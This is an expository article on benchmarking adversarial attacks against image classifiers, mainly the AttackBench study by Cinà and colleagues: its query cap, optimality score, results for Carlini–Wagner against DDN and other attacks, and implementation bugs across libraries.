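In 2020, Dong and colleagues built a common benchmark with 15 attacks, eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, using the original code and trained weights for each defence. They plotted accuracy against perturbation size and against the number of attack steps. Two defences can swap ranks as either increases.

Carlini–Wagner ran for 100 steps in the tests of perturbation size. In the tests of step count, it ran for 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps on CIFAR-10, but only 10 and 20 on ImageNet. In Rony and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet test, even a 100-step run produced perturbations about twice as large as a full run's. Withstanding 20 steps of Carlini–Wagner is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

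The attacks also had uneven budgets. The iterative L2 attack took 20 steps at every radius in a binary search, while DeepFool stopped at its first success. The curves are therefore better for comparing defences than for comparing attacks. Cinà and colleagues also object that readers have to judge the curves by eye, and that curves for models with different clean accuracy cannot be compared directly.

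### A cap of 2,000 passes

Cinà and colleagues released the AttackBench benchmark in 2024 and published a revised version in April 2025. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the inventors' own code. It includes the iterative L2 and Carlini–Wagner attacks but not L-BFGS.

Each implementation may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for 1,000 gradient evaluations. A limit on steps alone would favour implementations that use more passes per step. For example, the Carlini–Wagner attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) calculates the gradients of the two logits in the margin loss separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it used 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes. At that ratio, it would use about 3,200 backward passes for 1,000 forward passes.

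Cinà and colleagues enforce the cap without changing the attacks' code by wrapping the model in a program that counts the passes. Once an image reaches the cap, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but can't make progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial image found so far, because some attack programs return the image from their last step even if an earlier one was better.

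Fixed-radius attacks also need a search over the radius. For L2, the search starts at a radius of 1, doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success, and switches to binary search once it has both an upper and a lower limit. Splitting the 2,000 passes among ten radii leaves about 100 steps for each.

Cinà and colleagues shortened the Carlini–Wagner search to fit the cap and left all other settings at the library's defaults. A version that kept nine values of c would have about 111 steps for each.

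### How the optimality score works

A success rate at one radius depends heavily on which radius the tester picks. Cinà and colleagues instead use the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. They compare each attack's curve with that of a "best known" attack, built from the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image.

Take five images, one of which the network already gets wrong. These are the distances for the other four:

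| Image | Best known distance | Attack being scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | failed |

The best known curve starts at 80% accuracy and drops by 20 points at each of the four distances. It reaches zero at 0.8, and this value, ε₀, is where the comparison ends. The area under the best known curve is 0.40, and the area under the other attack's curve is 0.46. The score is:

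optimality = (a·ε₀ − A) / (a·ε₀ − A*)

Here a is the clean accuracy, A is the area for the attack and A* is the area for the best known distances. In the example, the score is (0.64 − 0.46) / (0.64 − 0.40) = 75%. An attack that matched every best known distance would score 100%, and one that found nothing within ε₀ would score 0%.

One very robust image can inflate the score, which is not a percentage of distance. If the fourth image needed a perturbation of 8 instead of 0.8, the same attack would score 99%, even though it still failed on that image and did no better on the others. The best known distances are only the smallest these programs found, so the true minimum may be smaller.

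Averaging the scores over several networks gives what Cinà and colleagues call global optimality.

### Carlini–Wagner against the leading attacks

Cinà and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on five networks, using V100 cards with 16 GB of memory. The table gives L2 results averaged over the five networks, except for the times, which are for an adversarially trained network. The averages for Carlini–Wagner, ALMA and the iterative L2 attack are calculated from the results for each network. AdvLib is the Adversarial Library, an attack library by Rony and Ben Ayed.

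| Attack and code | Success | Optimality | Forward, backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, AdvLib or Foolbox | 100% | 92.9% | 998, 998 | 278 s |
| AutoPGD, original | 100% | 92.9% | 775, 755 | 709 s |
| AutoPGD, several target labels, original | 100% | 92.2% | 522, 482 | 642 s |
| Primal-dual gradient descent, AdvLib | 99% | 91.7% | 994, 994 | 280 s |
| FMN, AdvLib | 99.5% | 90.8% | 998, 998 | 275 s |
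| Iterative L2, Foolbox | 99.9% | 88.3% | 999, 989 | 708 s |
| ALMA, AdvLib | 100% | 76.0% | 993, 993 | 281 s |
| Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | 96.6% | 81.8% | 913, 912 | 222 s |
| Carlini–Wagner, Foolbox | 99.8% | 78.6% | 650, 650 | 215 s |
| Carlini–Wagner, CleverHans | 87.1% | 78.3% | 1,000, 1,000 | 299 s |
| Carlini–Wagner, ART | 73.7% | 69.4% | 479, 1,520 | 307 s |
| Carlini–Wagner, Torchattacks | 79.5% | 64.8% | 305, 305 | 152 s |

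Within AttackBench's budget, the iterative L2 attack scored higher than every version of Carlini–Wagner. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite, but they gave the iterative attack only 10 steps at each radius and gave Carlini–Wagner nine times as many gradient evaluations as AttackBench allows. With about 100 steps at each of 10 radii, the simpler iterative attack is the better choice for a short run.

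The times are probably for a batch of 128 images. In a separate L∞ test on one image at a time, 1,000 steps of PGD took about 10 seconds. The same attack took 282 seconds on the adversarially trained network in the main test, or 2.2 seconds per image if that time covers a batch of 128. Attacking images one at a time would then take four or five times as long per image, even on a data-centre card.

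Attacks that made similar numbers of passes sometimes took different amounts of time. The iterative L2 attack took two and a half times as long as DDN with almost the same number of passes. On the same network, AdvLib's AutoPGD took 277 seconds and the original code took 709, although AdvLib's version made slightly more passes. AdvLib is the only one of these libraries whose fixed-radius attacks accept a different radius for each image. With the others, the search probably has to split the batch by radius, which leaves the GPU partly idle.

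### An ordinary network and four defended ones

The averages hide large differences between networks. This table gives the optimality of DDN, in Foolbox's version, and of each Carlini–Wagner implementation:

| CIFAR-10 network | DDN | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 58.2% | 58.3% | 44.0% | 46.6% | 60.3% |
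| Confidence-calibrated training | 97.9% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 44.8% |
| Gradient obfuscation | 83.2% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 61.2% | 58.0% | 69.3% |
| Adversarial training, augmented data | 96.6% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 95.5% | 68.8% | 84.4% |

On the undefended network, three of the five Carlini–Wagner versions came within 2.5 points of DDN, so a tester who already has one of them set up loses little by using it there. On the certified network, all five were at least 28 points behind DDN. CleverHans had the best Carlini–Wagner score on two of the defended networks and the worst on another, so no single library is a safe choice for every network.

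ALMA varied even more. It scored above 98% on the undefended and adversarially trained networks, but 62.5% on the confidence-calibrated one and 37.6% on the one with gradient obfuscation, a defence that makes gradients uninformative.

An attack counts as successful here however large the perturbation is, so a success rate well below 100% suggests that the attack isn't working properly. ART's Carlini–Wagner attack had a success rate of 36.9% on the network with gradient obfuscation. The network already misclassified about 34.5% of the images without any attack, so the attack changed hardly any predictions.

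The published scores for attacks that fail this often are doubtful. Torchattacks' AutoPGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on the same network, so it can't have found any adversarial images. Its optimality should be zero, but the table lists 56.1%. The 58.0% for ART's Carlini–Wagner attack may be just as unreliable. Comparisons between attacks that succeeded on nearly every image are much more reliable.

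### The missing ImageNet results

Before moving to ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues dropped some implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. They ran nine L2 implementations on 5,000 images and four networks, and the published table lists the best five:

| Attack and code | Success | Optimality | Forward, backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, AdvLib or Foolbox | 100% | 98.6% | 1,000, 1,000 | 336 s |
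| AutoPGD, several target labels, AdvLib | 99.9% | 98.1% | 670, 650 | 325 s |
| Iterative L2, Foolbox | 100% | 97.3% | 1,000, 990 | 1,252 s |
| FMN, original or AdvLib | 99.6% | 97.1% | 1,000, 1,000 | 363 s |
| AutoPGD, AdvLib | 100% | 95.9% | 1,000, 990 | 334 s |

The table doesn't include Carlini–Wagner, and it is unclear whether any version was among the nine. AttackBench therefore doesn't show how the attack performs on ImageNet under the cap. The closest evidence is the comparison by Rony, Granger and colleagues, in which a full Carlini–Wagner run found larger perturbations than 100 steps of DDN, FMN or ALMA.

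The iterative L2 attack came third, less than two points behind DDN, which again suggests that the large gap Chen and colleagues found on ImageNet came partly from how they ran the attack. However, it took nearly four times as long as DDN, so it is a poor substitute on a single GPU.

### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of code can matter more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, FMN averaged 90.8% in AdvLib and 53.9% in Foolbox. The iterative L2 attack averaged 88.3% in Foolbox and 22.6% in ART. Both versions of FMN succeeded on nearly every image, so success rates alone would not show the difference between them.

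Cinà and colleagues traced some of these gaps to default settings. ART's AutoPGD uses five random starts at each radius, while the original code and AdvLib use one. The extra starts use up the allowed passes before the search reaches small radii. ART's version scored 26% in the L1 norm, compared with 90.9% for the original. In L2, the scores were about 71.5% and 92.9%.

On ImageNet, the original AutoPGD code did much worse than AdvLib's version, scoring 36.2% in L2 against 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the ratio of logit differences. The choice of loss may not fully explain the gap, because the original scored about two points higher on CIFAR-10.

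Rounding also affects DDN's score. AdvLib's results include a version labelled "DDN-NQ", probably for "no quantisation", which doesn't round pixel values to whole grey levels. It scored 98.0% on both the undefended and the confidence-calibrated networks, while ordinary DDN scored 93.3% and 82.4% respectively. DDN's average of 92.9% is for the version without rounding. Adversarial images that must survive being saved as ordinary files will probably need somewhat larger perturbations.

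Cinà and colleagues also found outright programming errors:

- The original Brendel–Bethge program crashes unless every starting image has a wrong label.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool can fail on a whole batch because it looks up a label number that does not exist.
- Foolbox's FMN crashes in the version that minimises the number of changed pixels.

A weak default is more dangerous than a crash because the program finishes normally, with no sign that anything is wrong, and makes the model look more robust than it is. On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor warn that incorrect evaluations may have inflated published results.

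### Is the cap fair to Carlini–Wagner?

A thousand gradient evaluations is one ninetieth of a full Carlini–Wagner run, so the low scores measure only what the attack can do in a short time. Cinà and colleagues shortened the attack but otherwise kept each library's defaults, including learning rates that may suit much longer runs. Tuning the learning rate and the starting c, as Rony and colleagues did for their 100-step runs, might have raised the scores.

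The cap does not explain all of the gap, because some versions stopped well before reaching it. Foolbox's Carlini–Wagner attack used 301 of its 1,000 gradient evaluations on the network with gradient obfuscation, and Torchattacks' version used 201 on the undefended one. A higher cap would not have helped these two runs, which would have needed different settings for stopping and for the number of steps.

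Some cap was also necessary to keep running times practical. If AdvLib's 262 seconds on the undefended network is the time for 128 images, attacking all 10,000 takes 5.7 hours on a V100. At 90,000 gradient evaluations per image, the same test would take about three weeks for one network and one implementation.

A budget of 1,000 evaluations is realistic for someone with one graphics card. They take 6 seconds per image at the speed Rony and colleagues measured for Inception v3 on a GTX 1080 Ti. AttackBench is therefore useful for choosing which attack to run first on modest hardware, but it doesn't reliably show whether a full Carlini–Wagner run would find something that the faster attacks missed.

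### Any wrong label counts

AttackBench reports only untargeted results, even for the version of AutoPGD that aims at several labels in turn. It therefore gives no success rates for reaching a chosen label, and its distances are probably smaller than a targeted attack would need.

The ranking could also change, because a targeted attack may need more changes of direction to reach its label. The available evidence suggests DDN still outperforms a shortened Carlini–Wagner run. In Pintor and colleagues' targeted tests, with 1,000 forward passes per attack, DDN had a smaller median perturbation than Carlini–Wagner on all seven networks, though none of them was an ImageNet classifier.

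Rony and Pintor, who worked on the benchmark, also had a stake in its results, because Rony helped design DDN, ALMA and AdvLib, and Pintor helped design FMN. An independent repetition would therefore be useful, although the code is public and ALMA's low average suggests that they did not arrange the test to favour their own attacks.

### Later work and the leaderboard

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) used the AttackBench results to advise testers, without running new experiments. They note that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and that a certificate based on a weak attack would be poor evidence of robustness. They mainly recommend checking an attack's code before relying on it.

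They name DDN, AutoPGD, σ-zero (which minimises the number of changed pixels) and PDPGD, a primal-dual attack, among the attacks that consistently did best. That list covers several norms, so it can mislead someone who only needs L2. PDPGD was the best attack on CIFAR-10 in L1, but its average in L2 was about 76%, below three of the Carlini–Wagner versions.

Scionis and colleagues' smallest combination of L2 attacks from 2026 includes ALMA but not DDN. This is consistent with AttackBench's ranking, because an attack that does badly on some networks can still find the smallest perturbation for many images on others.

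AttackBench has an online leaderboard, so the ranking may have changed since the published tables. To add an attack, its developers submit a file with the distance, number of passes and running time for each image. Cinà and colleagues identify the images by a digital fingerprint to check that everyone used the same ones. If the new attack finds smaller perturbations than any before it, the best known curve moves and the older attacks' scores generally fall without being rerun.

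The score depends only on distances, so it can be compared directly between a gaming card and a data-centre card, but running times are comparable only on the same hardware.
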